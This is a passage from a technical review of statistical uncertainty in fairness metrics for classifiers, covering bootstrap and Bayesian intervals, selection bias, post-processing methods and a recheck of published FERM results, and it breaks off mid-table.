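The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling. It draws as many people as the group contains, with replacement, recomputes the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The percentile interval covers the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap needs no formula, which makes it convenient for complicated measures, but it can't generate outcomes that the sample lacks. If the classifier approved all ten creditworthy people in the sample, the approval rate is 100% in every resample.

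Other recent simulations give mixed results. In *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026), ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value 89–94% of the time with linear regression and 94–96% with logistic regression. A double bootstrap, which resamples the resamples, did better with linear regression but worse with logistic regression. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tested intervals for the F1 score, which combines the TPR with the share of positive predictions that are correct. With 30 to 100 examples, a tenth of them positive, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage. Adding a small artificial count to the data raised coverage to about 95%, because resamples could then include outcomes absent from the original data.

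A bootstrap interval for the absolute gap can never extend below zero, so an interval that lies above zero is not evidence of a gap. Resampling also adds noise to the sampling noise already in the data, which increases the upward bias. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance, the ordinary bootstrap interval for the variance between groups missed the true value of zero in all 1,000 repetitions. Correcting for both sources of noise raised the coverage to between 93% and 99.7% across their four scenarios. With two groups, it is simpler to bootstrap the signed difference.

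#### The Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for each group's TPR and updates it with the data. With a flat prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the updated distribution, or posterior, after TP approvals and FN refusals among the creditworthy is Beta(1 + TP, 1 + FN). To get an interval for the gap, the analyst draws a TPR from each group's posterior, subtracts one from the other, repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the differences. The same draws give the probability that the gap is below the tolerance, which designers often want to know.

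The prior strongly influences estimates in a small cell. A flat prior in effect adds one approval and one refusal, which pulls each estimate towards 0.5. Suppose both groups have a true TPR of 0.95. In a group with ten positives, the average estimate is (9.5 + 1)/12 = 0.875, while in a group with thousands it stays close to 0.95. The prior therefore creates an average gap of 0.075. The interval is wide enough to show the uncertainty, but the point estimate alone is misleading.

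#### The size-adaptive test

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) combines two of these methods. Its test compares a group with the rest of the data. For equal opportunity, it counts the approved and refused positives in each. If all four counts are at least 30, the test uses the normal approximation. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian posterior with a flat prior. It reports a violation if the 95% interval for the difference in TPR excludes zero. At a TPR of 0.80, a group needs about 150 positives to have 30 refusals, so the test uses the Bayesian method for many benchmark groups.

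For one group of only two people in Adult, the normal approximation and the bootstrap both gave a demographic parity interval from −0.204 to −0.192, which looks extremely precise. The Bayesian interval ran from −0.190 to 0.488. For a group of 1,522, all three methods agreed to within about 0.003. The cut-off of 30 is a rule of thumb, but lowering it to 10 only raised the number of violations found, across all groups and 20 random splits of Adult, from 1,097 to 1,098. Lowering it to 1 raised the number to 1,159, because the normal approximation's false precision then produced some spurious violations.

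The method also shows when a group is too small to test. If a classifier rejects 30% of people overall, it must reject at least 6 people in a group of 10 for the test to find the group disadvantaged. If it rejects 90% overall, the group must have at least 35 members, even if the classifier rejects all of them. The same numbers apply to equal opportunity when one counts only people with positive labels.

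A significance test doesn't settle whether a classifier satisfies a fairness constraint. The test will detect a gap of 0.01 in a very large group, even though that gap is well within the tolerance, and will miss a gap of 0.30 in a very small group. Testing every group at the 5% level would also make about two out of 40 groups with no gap appear to have one.

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, prefer to give experts a confidence interval for each group and let them judge which differences matter. This conveys more than a verdict does, but readers can wrongly take overlapping intervals to mean that the difference is not significant. Suppose two groups with 100 positives each have TPRs of 0.80 and 0.67. Their 95% intervals overlap, yet the interval for the difference runs from 0.01 to 0.25, which excludes zero. Reporting the interval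 for the difference as well avoids this confusion.

Choosing a different interval cannot make up for missing data. Petersen and colleagues applied their approach to 4,652 records of young offenders in Catalonia, using 20% as the test set. Even after excluding groups with fewer than 100 test cases, they found the uncertainty in small groups so high that reliable statements about fairness were nearly impossible. They argue that broad representation of groups is at least as important in a test set as in a training set.

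### Adding unlabelled data

Labels are often harder to obtain than features. A bank has a score for each new borrower immediately, but may wait years to learn whether they repay. Ji and colleagues use the scores of unlabelled people to improve the estimate of the gap. Their method has three steps:

1. Use the labelled examples to fit a curve for each group that converts the model's score into a probability of a positive label. The groups' curves share a common prior, so a small group borrows information from a larger one.
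2. Apply the curve to everyone without a label. A person with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a positive and 0.3 of a negative.
3. Combine these fractional counts with the labelled examples, and repeat the calculation over many plausible curves to obtain an interval.

The table gives the average error in the estimated TPR gap, in percentage points, for a small neural network and 200 labelled examples. Each figure is an average over 100 random choices of those examples.

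| Dataset and groups | Measured gap, labels only | Bayesian with flat prior, labels only | Bayesian with unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.3 | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 16.8 | 15.0 | 4.8 |
| COMPAS, sex | 10.0 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| German Credit, age | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

The flat prior helped only a little, while the unlabelled data reduced the error by more than two thirds on three of the four datasets. The error on German Credit would be larger if measured against the whole population of borrowers. Ji and colleagues treated the gap on the full test set as the truth, and the 200 labelled examples already made up 60% of that set's 334 people.

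If the fitted curve has the wrong shape, more labels may not help. For a naive Bayes classifier on Adult, the average error in the estimated gap between men and women was 11.7 points with 40 labels and still 11.5 with 200. The intervals also became overconfident as the number of labels grew. On Adult by race, the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value fell from 99.9% with 10 labels to 92.3% with 100.

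The method assumes that labelled and unlabelled people come from the same population. This may be true of recent borrowers whose loans are still running, but is unlikely to be true of applicants the bank refused. The method is also little use to a researcher using an ordinary benchmark, where every test example already has a label.

### Why the spread over repeated splits is not a confidence interval

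Many papers split a dataset into training and test sets several times and report the mean and standard deviation of the results. The standard deviation describes how much the results vary from split to split. Because every split reuses the same dataset, dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of splits does not give the standard error of the mean, as it would if each split used new people.

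Suppose the smaller group in a dataset has 30 positives, each test set contains ten of them, and the TPR is 0.80. Even if training always produced the same model, the measured TPR would have a standard deviation of about 0.10 across splits. With 100 splits, the naive standard error of the average TPR is 0.01. But every split draws on the same 30 people, so the real standard error is √(0.16/30) ≈ 0.073, however many splits the researcher makes.

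In general, if R results each have variance σ² and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/R)

Adding splits reduces only the second term. In ten-fold cross-validation, each tenth of the data serves once as the test set, and the ten training sets overlap heavily. With ρ = 0.1, a common approximation, the variance of the mean is 0.19σ². The naive calculation gives 0.09σ² on average, because positive correlation also makes the results from different folds more similar. The real standard error is about 1.45 times the naive one.

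Averaging the DEO over splits also preserves its upward bias. With ten positives in each test set and no true gap, the expected average is about 0.10 however many splits are used. A better estimate comes from averaging the signed differences, or adding up the counts from all folds, before taking the absolute value.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems, computed confidence intervals by resampling the test set 5,000 times while keeping each trained model fixed. Such an interval covers the uncertainty about one model's gap, but it doesn't show how far the gap would move if the designer retrained the model with new data or another random seed.

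### The re-evaluation of FERM

*Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* applies a Bayesian analysis to FERM and several alternatives, in experiments that closely follow those of Donini and colleagues. For each group, it models all four outcome counts together, with a flat prior. The resulting joint distribution of accuracy and the TPR gap can be used to compute the probability that one method is better than another on both. Two methods count as equivalent if they differ by at most 0.01 on each.

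For cross-validation, the researchers add up the counts from all K folds and divide them by 1 + (K − 1)ρ to allow for correlation. With ten folds and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 30 positives count as about 16. They also estimate ρ separately for each method, since some methods are less stable than others.

The table shows five of their comparisons. The post-processed models use the method of Hardt and colleagues.

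| Dataset | Methods compared | Accuracy | TPR gap | Probability that the first is better on both | Probability that the second is better on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Kernel SVM and kernel FERM | 0.84 and 0.83 | 0.07 and 0.09 | 0.41 | Not given |
| Adult | Linear SVM and linear FERM | 0.805 and 0.801 | 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| German Credit | Kernel FERM and post-processed kernel SVM | 0.73 and 0.71 | 0.05 and 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
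| German Credit | Linear FERM and post-processed linear SVM | 0.69 and 0.61 | 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| German Credit | Post-processed kernel SVM and post-processed linear SVM | 0.71 and 0.61 | 0.11 and 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

In four of the five rows, the first method has both the higher accuracy and the smaller gap, but the probability that it is really better on both is always below one half. For Adult, the official test set has only about 590 high-earning women, so at a TPR of about 0.60 each model's gap has a standard error of about 0.02, which is as large as the difference between the two gaps (0.07 and 0.09).

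Some of the German probabilities are harder to accept. Linear FERM was more accurate than the post-processed linear SVM by 0.08, and the standard error of that difference is only 0.03 to 0.04, even with an allowance for correlated folds. There should therefore be little chance that linear FERM is less accurate, yet the probability that it is worse on both measures is given as 0.22. In the last row, the probabilities favour the method with the worse averages on both measures. The posteriors may come from a different cross-validation run than the quoted averages.

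The wide variation in the German results is clear without these probabilities. The researchers repeated ten-fold cross-validation 10,000 times with different random folds, and the TPR gap varied more than accuracy did. They then looked for the narrowest 95% region that contained nearly all the repeated results. For the post-processed linear SVM, the region based on a conventional estimate of ρ contained only 87% of them, while the region based on the researchers' own estimate contained 99%.

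This tests stability, which is weaker than testing coverage. All 10,000 repetitions shuffle the same 1,000 borrowers, so a region that contains every result could still miss the gap in the population those borrowers came from. The samples that Jourdan and colleagues used come closer to testing coverage, at least at the smallest size, where each sample has 10,000 biographies drawn from a pool of about 400,000.

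### Deciding whether a dataset can answer the question

A researcher can do most of the calculation before training any constrained model. The table assumes a TPR of 0.80 and a second group large enough to add almost no error. A gap counts as detectable if its 95% interval would exclude zero about 80% of the time, which requires a true gap of 2.8 standard errors.

| Smallest positive cell | Standard error | 95% margin | Average DEO if there is no gap | Detectable gap |
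|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.126 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.073 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 246 | 0.026 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The figures for ten positives are rough because the normal approximation is poor for so small a sample. Ten positives are also too few to reveal an advantage for the smaller group, since the classifier would approve all ten about 11% of the time even if the true TPR were 0.80 in both groups.

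1. Count the positive test examples in each group. If some people appear more than once, count people instead of rows.
2. Compute the detectable gap and compare it with the gap of the unconstrained model. For young borrowers in German Credit, a 30% test set has about 33 positives and a detectable gap of about 0.21, but Han and colleagues measured an average gap of only 0.08. For women in Adult, the detectable gap is about 0.065 at a TPR of 0.60, just below the average gap of 0.08 in the same experiments.
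3. Compare the margin with the tolerance. To confirm that a gap is at most ε, the whole interval has to lie between −ε and ε. With 246 positives the margin is already 0.05, so only a measured gap of zero could confirm a tolerance of 0.05. An 80% chance of confirming it, when the true gap is zero, requires about 670 positives.
4. If the cell is too small, use a larger test set, add up the counts from all cross-validation folds, or choose another dataset. Merging small groups also raises the count, but it can hide a gap between the groups that were merged. If none of this is possible, publish the counts and don't rank methods by their DEO.
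5. If the cell is large enough, compute an interval for the signed gap, using the normal approximation when all four counts are at least 30 and the Bayesian posterior otherwise. An interval within the tolerance confirms the constraint, and one entirely outside it shows a violation. If the interval contains the limit, treat the result as undecided. In *Same Model, Different People*, running the same models under different numerical settings changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the limit of 0.05, and none of the 43 whose interval excluded it.

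## Selecting models and comparing methods fairly

A fairness method usually produces many candidate models, one for each combination of tolerance, penalty strength and other settings. The researcher picks one by its results on a validation set, then reports its results on a test set. Noise in the measured fairness gap affects both which model is picked and the result reported for it.

### The smallest gap among many

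Suppose a bank trains 50 models that all have a true gap of 0.10. Its validation set has 100 creditworthy people in the smaller group, so each measured gap has a standard error of about 0.04. If the 50 errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would average about 0.016. In practice the errors are correlated, because the bank tests every model on the same 100 people. With a correlation of 0.75, the smallest measured gap would still average only about 0.06, although the true gap of the model the bank picks is 0.10.

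Choosing a model by accuracy causes less bias than choosing by fairness gap, because accuracy uses everyone in the validation set. With 1,000 people and an accuracy of 0.80, its standard error is about 0.013. Measuring the chosen model on a separate test set removes the bias, but only if the test results played no part in the choice. Donini and colleagues tune FERM partly by its fairness gap, so this bias is relevant to their results.

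### Constraints that hold only on the training data

A large neural network can classify every training example correctly, so that its training TPR is 1 in both groups and the training gap is zero, whatever the gap among new applicants. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, measured how much less closely such networks meet a fairness constraint on new data than on training data. They trained an image network on CelebA to recognise blond hair and used the grid-search version of the reductions approach to impose equalised odds between men and women.

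The FIFA method changes the training loss so that examples from small groups need a wider margin to count as correct. This pushes the decision boundary away from the groups with the least data. The table compares this loss with the standard one. Balanced error is the average of the error rates on the two labels, calculated here from the published combined scores.

| Tolerance | Loss | Violation, training | Violation, test | Balanced error, test |
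|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Standard | 6.7% | 20.3% | 7.7% |
| 0.01 | FIFA | 5.3% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| 0.05 | Standard | 9.5% | 17.9% | 8.2% |
| 0.05 | FIFA | 2.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |
| 0.10 | Standard | 11.4% | 26.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.10 | FIFA | 3.1% | 2.7% | 10.4% |

With the standard loss and a tolerance of 0.01, the fairness violation was three times as large on the test data as in training, while the balanced error hardly changed (7.6% in training and 7.7% on the test set). Checking only the error rate for overfitting would have missed the problem. Simple models are much less prone to overfitting the constraint. For a logistic regression on Adult at the same tolerance, the violation was 6.8% in training and 6.7% on the test set.

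FIFA's advantage is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Deng and colleagues chose the settings for each method by its loss on the test set, and FIFA had several more settings to tune. At two of the three tolerances, its violation was lower on the test data than in training, which tends to happen when settings are chosen on the test set. FIFA still did better when they repeated the experiment 20 times with the chosen settings, but those runs used the same test set. FIFA also raised the balanced error by one to three percentage points.

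### The random seed

Neural networks add another source of variation because their initial weights are random and the training examples are shuffled before each epoch, or pass through the data. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network on ACSIncome 50 times with different random choices and the same data split. The average of the TPR and FPR gaps between men and women varied widely between runs, while the F1 score varied much less. Three methods for reducing this average gap did not remove the variation.

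Nearly all of the variation between runs came from shuffling the data. Most of it disappeared when Ganesh and colleagues fixed the order of the data and changed only the initial weights, but it remained when they fixed the initial weights and changed the order. The last few updates before training stops have the strongest effect, and they affect under-represented groups most because the network's predictions for those groups are the least certain. Since every run used the same test set, this variation is in addition to the sampling error in the test data.

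The gap also swung from epoch to epoch within a single run, long after accuracy had settled. Ganesh and colleagues suggest using this spread to estimate the spread between runs with less compute. They also designed data orders that could widen or narrow the gap within one epoch, with little effect on overall accuracy. The swings between epochs create another opportunity for biased selection, because a researcher who stops at the epoch with the smallest validation gap is choosing among hundreds of noisy candidates.

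FERM with an SVM avoids this problem because its training is a convex optimization with a single best solution. The result therefore depends on the data split but not on the seed.

### Choosing what to report

A researcher can also make a model look fair by selecting which results to publish. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) describe two ways to do this. The researcher can search through sensitive attributes while keeping the fairness measure fixed, or search through measures while keeping the attribute fixed.

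They demonstrated both with the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), a US health survey. A logistic regression predicted how heavily each person uses medical services. Of 12 fairness measures, 8 indicated bias against black people and 4 indicated bias against white people. Someone who wanted to defend the model could report only one of those four.

The data also contained 134 binary attributes that could define groups, and testing them all at the 5% level would produce about seven apparent gaps by chance. Meding and Hagendorff therefore widen the confidence intervals to allow for the number of tests. For race, the difference in TPR was −12.1 points, with an ordinary 95% interval from −23.8 to −0.3. The corrected interval ran from −33.4 to 9.3, so the gap was no longer statistically significant.

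That correction suits someone who searched through all 134 attributes. It is too strict for an auditor who set out to test race alone, and a company could abuse it by adding irrelevant attributes until a real gap stopped being significant. Choosing and justifying the attributes and the measure before seeing any results avoids both problems, and Meding and Hagendorff also recommend it.

### Post-processing with ROC curves

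Any comparison of fairness methods should include post-processing, because it takes little computation and works with any model that produces scores. Hardt and colleagues explain it with receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves. For each group, every threshold gives a false positive rate and a true positive rate. Plotting the false positive rate horizontally and the true positive rate vertically gives the group's curve, which runs from (0, 0), where the bank approves nobody, to (1, 1), where it approves everyone.

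For equal opportunity, the designer picks a true positive rate (TPR) and finds the threshold at which each group reaches it. The loss from errors is a convex function of the TPR, so a simple search finds the best value. If the groups' ROC curves are continuous, the result is one fixed threshold per group.

Equalised odds is harder because both groups must be at the same point, and their curves may meet only at the two ends. If the bank tosses a weighted coin to choose between two thresholds, it can reach any point on the straight line between their points on the curve. For each group, it can therefore reach the whole region between the diagonal and the group's curve with any dents filled in. The solution is the best point in the overlap of the groups' regions, so the group with the less informative scores limits the result for everyone.

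In the loan example from the first section, Models 1, 2 and 3 put group b at the points (0.10, 0.60), (0.175, 0.70) and (0.325, 0.80). Model 1 puts group a at (0.20, 0.80). With the thresholds listed there, the best point that both groups can reach is (0.175, 0.70). Group b reaches it with Model 2's threshold. The bank can move group a to the same point by keeping Model 1's threshold and randomly refusing one in eight of the people above it, which multiplies both of the group's rates by 0.875. Accuracy falls from 0.800 to 0.7625.

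Cruz and Hardt add a tolerance r to this method. Each group now has its own point, and the points may differ by at most r in either rate. If π(g) is the share of all applicants who are creditworthy and in group g, and ν(g) is the share who are defaulters in group g, the problem is

minimise Σ [ν(g) FPR(g) + π(g) (1 − TPR(g))], summing over the groups

subject to |FPR(g) − FPR(h)| ≤ r and |TPR(g) − TPR(h)| ≤ r for every pair of groups g and h

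with each group's point inside its region. The objective and all the limits are linear, so standard software usually solves the problem in a few seconds. In the loan example, r = 0.10 gives Model 2, with an accuracy of 0.795 and no randomisation.

Post-processing works well if the model's scores are good. Hardt and colleagues prove that the post-processed classifier's error rate is at most 2√2 × d higher than that of the best fair classifier. Here d is the distance between the model's scores and the ideal ones, measured as the largest difference, across all groups, labels and thresholds, in the share of people who score above the threshold. At d = 0.01, the gap in error rate is at most 2.8 percentage points.

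### The Cruz and Hardt comparison

Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors distorted earlier comparisons between post-processing and more elaborate methods. Many papers had reported that the more elaborate methods performed better, as researchers had long assumed they would.

One error is to compare methods at different tolerances. Researchers usually applied post-processing with exact equality, while the competing methods left some gap. In the loan example, post-processing with a tolerance of 0.10 has an accuracy of 0.795, so it dominates a competitor with a gap of 0.10 and an accuracy of 0.78. If the competitor were compared only with exact equalised odds, which has an accuracy of 0.7625, it would look like a reasonable compromise.

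The other error is to start from different base models. If one method uses boosted decision trees and post-processing uses a logistic regression, the trees may win because they predict better. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt introduce unprocessing, which recovers an unconstrained classifier from a constrained one. Their full procedure has five steps:

1. Train all the models, with and without fairness methods, and compute their scores on validation data.
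2. Unprocess each model by choosing the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, with no limit on the gap.
3. Select the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing.
4. Post-process that one model at a series of tolerances, from zero up to its own unconstrained gap, in steps of 0.01.
5. Compare the results on test data with all the original models.

The procedure ignores the gap when it selects the model, so it avoids the selection bias described above.

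Cruz and Hardt used gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They trained these models alone and with five fairness methods, two of them pre-processing and three in-training, including both versions of the reductions approach. Not every method works with every model, which left 20 pairings. They trained each pairing with 50 random settings, for 1,000 models per experiment. They ran 11 experiments, for 11,000 models in total: the five Folktables tasks with four racial groups, the same tasks with two, and MEPS. The datasets ranged from 49,000 to 2.3 million rows.

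In every experiment, post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat all the other models at every level of the equalised-odds gap, within 95% confidence intervals. It was also fast, whereas the exponentiated-gradient method, one of the two best competitors, took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting.

The most accurate model did not always come from ordinary training. With four racial groups, the selected models were as follows.

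| Task | Most accurate model after unprocessing |
|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Gradient boosting |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Gradient boosting |
| ACSTravelTime | Gradient boosting with correlation remover (pre-processing) |
| ACSEmployment | Gradient boosting with correlation remover (pre-processing) |
| ACSMobility | Gradient boosting with grid search (in-training) |

On three of the five tasks, the scores used for post-processing came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt reason that this method must have found more accurate scores, since otherwise unprocessing would not have produced the most accurate classifier. The extra computing time may be one cause. The study supports post-processing the best available scores, but it does not rule out that fairness methods help find them.

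### Where post-processing falls short

Post-processing needs each applicant's group at decision time. A comparison in which only post-processing uses the group does not help a bank that is not allowed to use that information.

Exact equalised odds may also require randomised decisions, as it did for group a in the loan example. Allowing a tolerance often, but not always, removes this requirement.

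Post-processing can also fail completely if the original model has discarded useful information. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, show this with an example that leaves the error rate general. In one case of it, half the people have a positive label, group membership matches the label 95% of the time, and a single feature matches it 90% of the time. Group membership is the better guide when the two disagree, so the most accurate classifier relies on it alone, approving everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Post-processing works only from those decisions, so it can equalise the error rates only by treating everyone alike, which gives an accuracy of 50%. A classifier that used the feature alone would satisfy equalised odds with an accuracy of 90%.

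The failure disappears if the model outputs well-estimated probabilities instead of decisions. In the favoured group, the probability of a positive label is 0.99 with the feature and 0.68 without it. In the other group, the probabilities are 0.32 and 0.01. A threshold of 0.8 for the favoured group and 0.2 for the other recovers the classifier that uses the feature alone.

Woodworth and colleagues show that the problem can return when a model has to be simple, for example because it may use only one feature. The model then uses group membership and ignores the other feature, even if it estimates probabilities. The hinge loss can also cause the problem, because the best hinge-loss model outputs only a decision. In earlier comparisons with FERM, *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* post-processed SVMs, which minimise the hinge loss, so its poor results are weak evidence against post-processing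 a good probability model.

They conclude that training itself should take fairness into account. Their procedure trains a classifier under an approximate fairness constraint on half of the data, then post-processes it on the other half. They prove that this procedure uses data optimally up to a constant factor, and that minimising the training error under a constraint without post-processing does not.

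Cruz and Hardt found no such failure among their 11,000 models, probably because gradient boosting estimates probabilities well on large tabular datasets. They did not test images or text, and they left out German Credit and COMPAS because of problems with those datasets. MEPS, their smallest dataset, had the widest confidence intervals. With only ten or twenty positives in a group, the thresholds would be unreliable, because post-processing would estimate each group's curve from those few people. Cruz and Hardt also did not test FERM, so their results do not show how it compares with post-processing on the small datasets that Donini and colleagues used.

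### Rankings in other benchmarks

Other comparisons do not give a stable ranking of methods. Ganesh and colleagues cite Friedler and colleagues (2019), who found that fairness results depended noticeably on the split between training and test data. A ranking from one split may therefore not hold on another. The benchmark by Han and colleagues standardises preprocessing and reports several measures of performance, partly because accuracy is misleading when labels are biased. But it covers only in-training methods, so it cannot show whether any of them is better than post-processing.

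Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, compare four pre-processing methods by measuring the data before and after each one. On German Credit, learned fair representations gave all 1,000 borrowers a positive label, so the transformed data scored perfectly on demographic parity. Reweighing achieved the same parity without changing any labels, so the fairness score alone would not distinguish the two methods. On COMPAS, learned fair representations cut the number of positive labels from 2,795 to 161. Oldfield and colleagues rightly warn that such data may be unusable.

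Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, propose a new penalty for neural networks, based on a measure of the distance between the two groups' prediction distributions. They report smaller gaps than with earlier penalties on five datasets, with competitive accuracy. They justify the penalty partly by showing that, for normal distributions, this distance is never larger than the widely used Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is a weak argument, because halving any penalty also makes it smaller without making it control the gap any better.

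#### A foundation model for fair predictions

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison by number of tasks. A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on a huge number of datasets. Given labelled examples from a new task, it predicts the remaining labels without further training. Kenfack and colleagues trained such a model, FairTFM, on 300,000 synthetic datasets, treating a randomly chosen feature in each as the sensitive attribute. One part of the network is trained to predict that attribute, while the shared layers are trained to prevent this. A weight λ controls the strength of the training against prediction.

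The evaluation of FairTFM covers 120 tasks, which combine the five Folktables problems with three sensitive attributes and eight states. The table gives average accuracies and TPR gaps. The last column, which is not from the paper, estimates how accurate TabPFNv2.5, a strong ordinary foundation model, would be at the same gap if its owner replaced its predictions for a random share of people with the more common label. This shrinks the gap in proportion to the share replaced. The calculation assumes that always giving the more common label is 64% accurate on average, as it is with the national label shares.

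| Model | Accuracy | TPR gap | Accuracy of the random mixture at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 | 0.770 | 0.098 | 0.770 |
| Logistic regression | 0.728 | 0.094 | 0.765 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 0.729 | 0.065 | 0.726 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 0.711 | 0.051 | 0.708 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 0.688 | 0.025 | 0.673 |

FairTFM with λ = 0.7 is as accurate as logistic regression, and its gap is a third smaller than TabPFNv2.5's. But the random mixture comes within 0.3 points of FairTFM's accuracy at the same gap. Even at λ = 25, FairTFM's advantage is only about 1.5 points, and the 64% is approximate. Kenfack and colleagues did not include a constant prediction or post-processing in their comparison.

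The comparison also involves different base models, since FairTFM uses a much smaller network than TabPFNv2.5. Kenfack and colleagues therefore trained the same small network without the fairness components and compared it with FairTFM on ten tasks. FairTFM with λ = 0.7 reached almost the same accuracy with consistently smaller fairness gaps. This second comparison is better evidence that the method works. A larger network might improve the trade-off.

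They also compared FairTFM with the exponentiated-gradient method on 12 tasks from older datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. They tried tolerances from 0.01 to 0.90 for boosted trees under demographic parity. The gap was 0.068 at the strictest tolerance and 0.066 at the loosest, compared with 0.100 for unconstrained trees. A tolerance of 0.90 should have almost no effect, so the setting they varied apparently did not limit the gap. They also compared selectively, judging each version of the baseline only on the measure it targeted. The demographic parity version at a tolerance of 0.02 had a TPR gap, which it did not target, of 0.054 and an accuracy of 0.778, compared with 0.056 and 0.752 for FairTFM with λ = 0.7.

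Model selection is also a problem because the published frontiers include FairTFM models saved at several stages of training. Kenfack and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best of them would require validation data. In their tables, they avoid this choice by using only the last stage.

Averages over 120 tasks also hide problems with individual tasks. For race, the tasks compare only white and black people, and Cruz and Hardt found unconstrained gaps below 0.01 between these groups on the national data for ACSMobility and ACSEmployment. Sixteen of the 120 tasks therefore probably have little racial gap to remove. Each task has only about 3,500 to 12,000 rows, a fifth of which are used for testing, so some of the measured gaps must be mostly noise. Noise also favours models that give nearly everyone the same label, because a TPR close to 0 or 1 varies less between samples.

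### A protocol for comparisons

The following steps avoid most of these problems.

1. Choose the sensitive attribute, the fairness measure and the tolerances before training, and publish the reasons. State whether the methods may use the group at decision time, and apply the same rule to all of them.
2. Give every method the same base model, features and number of settings to try. Where a method requires its own type of model, unprocess it and compare its unconstrained accuracy with that of the others.
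3. Select settings, epochs and thresholds on validation data, with the same selection rule for every method. Use the test set once.
4. Compare methods at the same tolerance, and report the gap each one actually reaches on the test data. Include relaxed post-processing of the most accurate model if the rules on group membership allow it.
5. Use the same splits for every method, repeat the experiment over several splits and seeds, and calculate the difference between methods within each split. Suppose one method approves 8 of the smaller group's 100 creditworthy members whom another refuses, and refuses 2 whom the other approves. The difference in TPR is 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.03. Treating the two results as independent would give about 0.06.
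6. Include trivial baselines: a classifier that gives everyone the more common label, and random mixtures of that classifier with the unconstrained model. A fairness method that doesn't beat the mixtures has achieved nothing beyond ignoring some of the model's predictions.
7. Give confidence intervals for both accuracy and the signed gap.
8. Report each dataset separately. An average gap over COMPAS, where a positive label may mean no rearrest, and ACSMobility, where it means not having moved house, has no clear interpretation. A method can also improve the average through one dataset with a large gap while making the others worse.

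## Rechecking the published FERM results

The evidence for FERM on real data comes mainly from one table in Donini and colleagues' paper. They conclude that FERM outperforms the state of the art on four of five datasets and is competitive on the fifth.

### The experiment

The table covers five datasets, described here as in the supplement to the preprint by Donini and colleagues.

| Dataset | Label to predict | Groups | Rows |
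|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | Normal heartbeat or arrhythmia | Men and women | 452 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | White and other | 6,172 |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Men and women | 32,561 for training, 12,661 for testing |
| German Credit | Good or bad credit risk | Foreign workers and others | 1,700 |
| Drug | Whether the person has ever used heroin | White and other | 1,885 |

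The researchers compared FERM, with its tolerance set to zero, against an ordinary SVM, the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues applied to that SVM, and the 2017 method of Zafar and colleagues, which they ran only in its linear form. Every SVM has a parameter C, and a larger C means a weaker penalty on large weights. The researchers tried 30 values of C from 0.0001 to 10,000. With an RBF kernel, they tried each value with four kernel widths, for a total of 120 settings.

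They chose among the settings by ten-fold cross-validation with their 90% rule, which picks the setting with the lowest DEO among those with at least 90% of the best accuracy. They also tuned one SVM for accuracy alone. They tested each method once on Adult, and on the other datasets they repeated the procedure ten times and reported means and standard deviations.

These are the Adult and German Credit results with the sensitive attribute among the features.

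| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: DEO | German: accuracy | German: DEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF SVM, tuned for accuracy | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 0.12 ± 0.05 |
| RBF SVM, tuned by the 90% rule | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.06 |
| RBF SVM, post-processed | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.11 ± 0.18 |
| RBF FERM | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Linear SVM, tuned for accuracy | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.71 ± 0.06 | 0.17 ± 0.05 |
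| Linear SVM, post-processed | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.61 ± 0.15 | 0.15 ± 0.13 |
| Zafar and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.13 ± 0.11 |
| Linear FERM | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.05 ± 0.03 |

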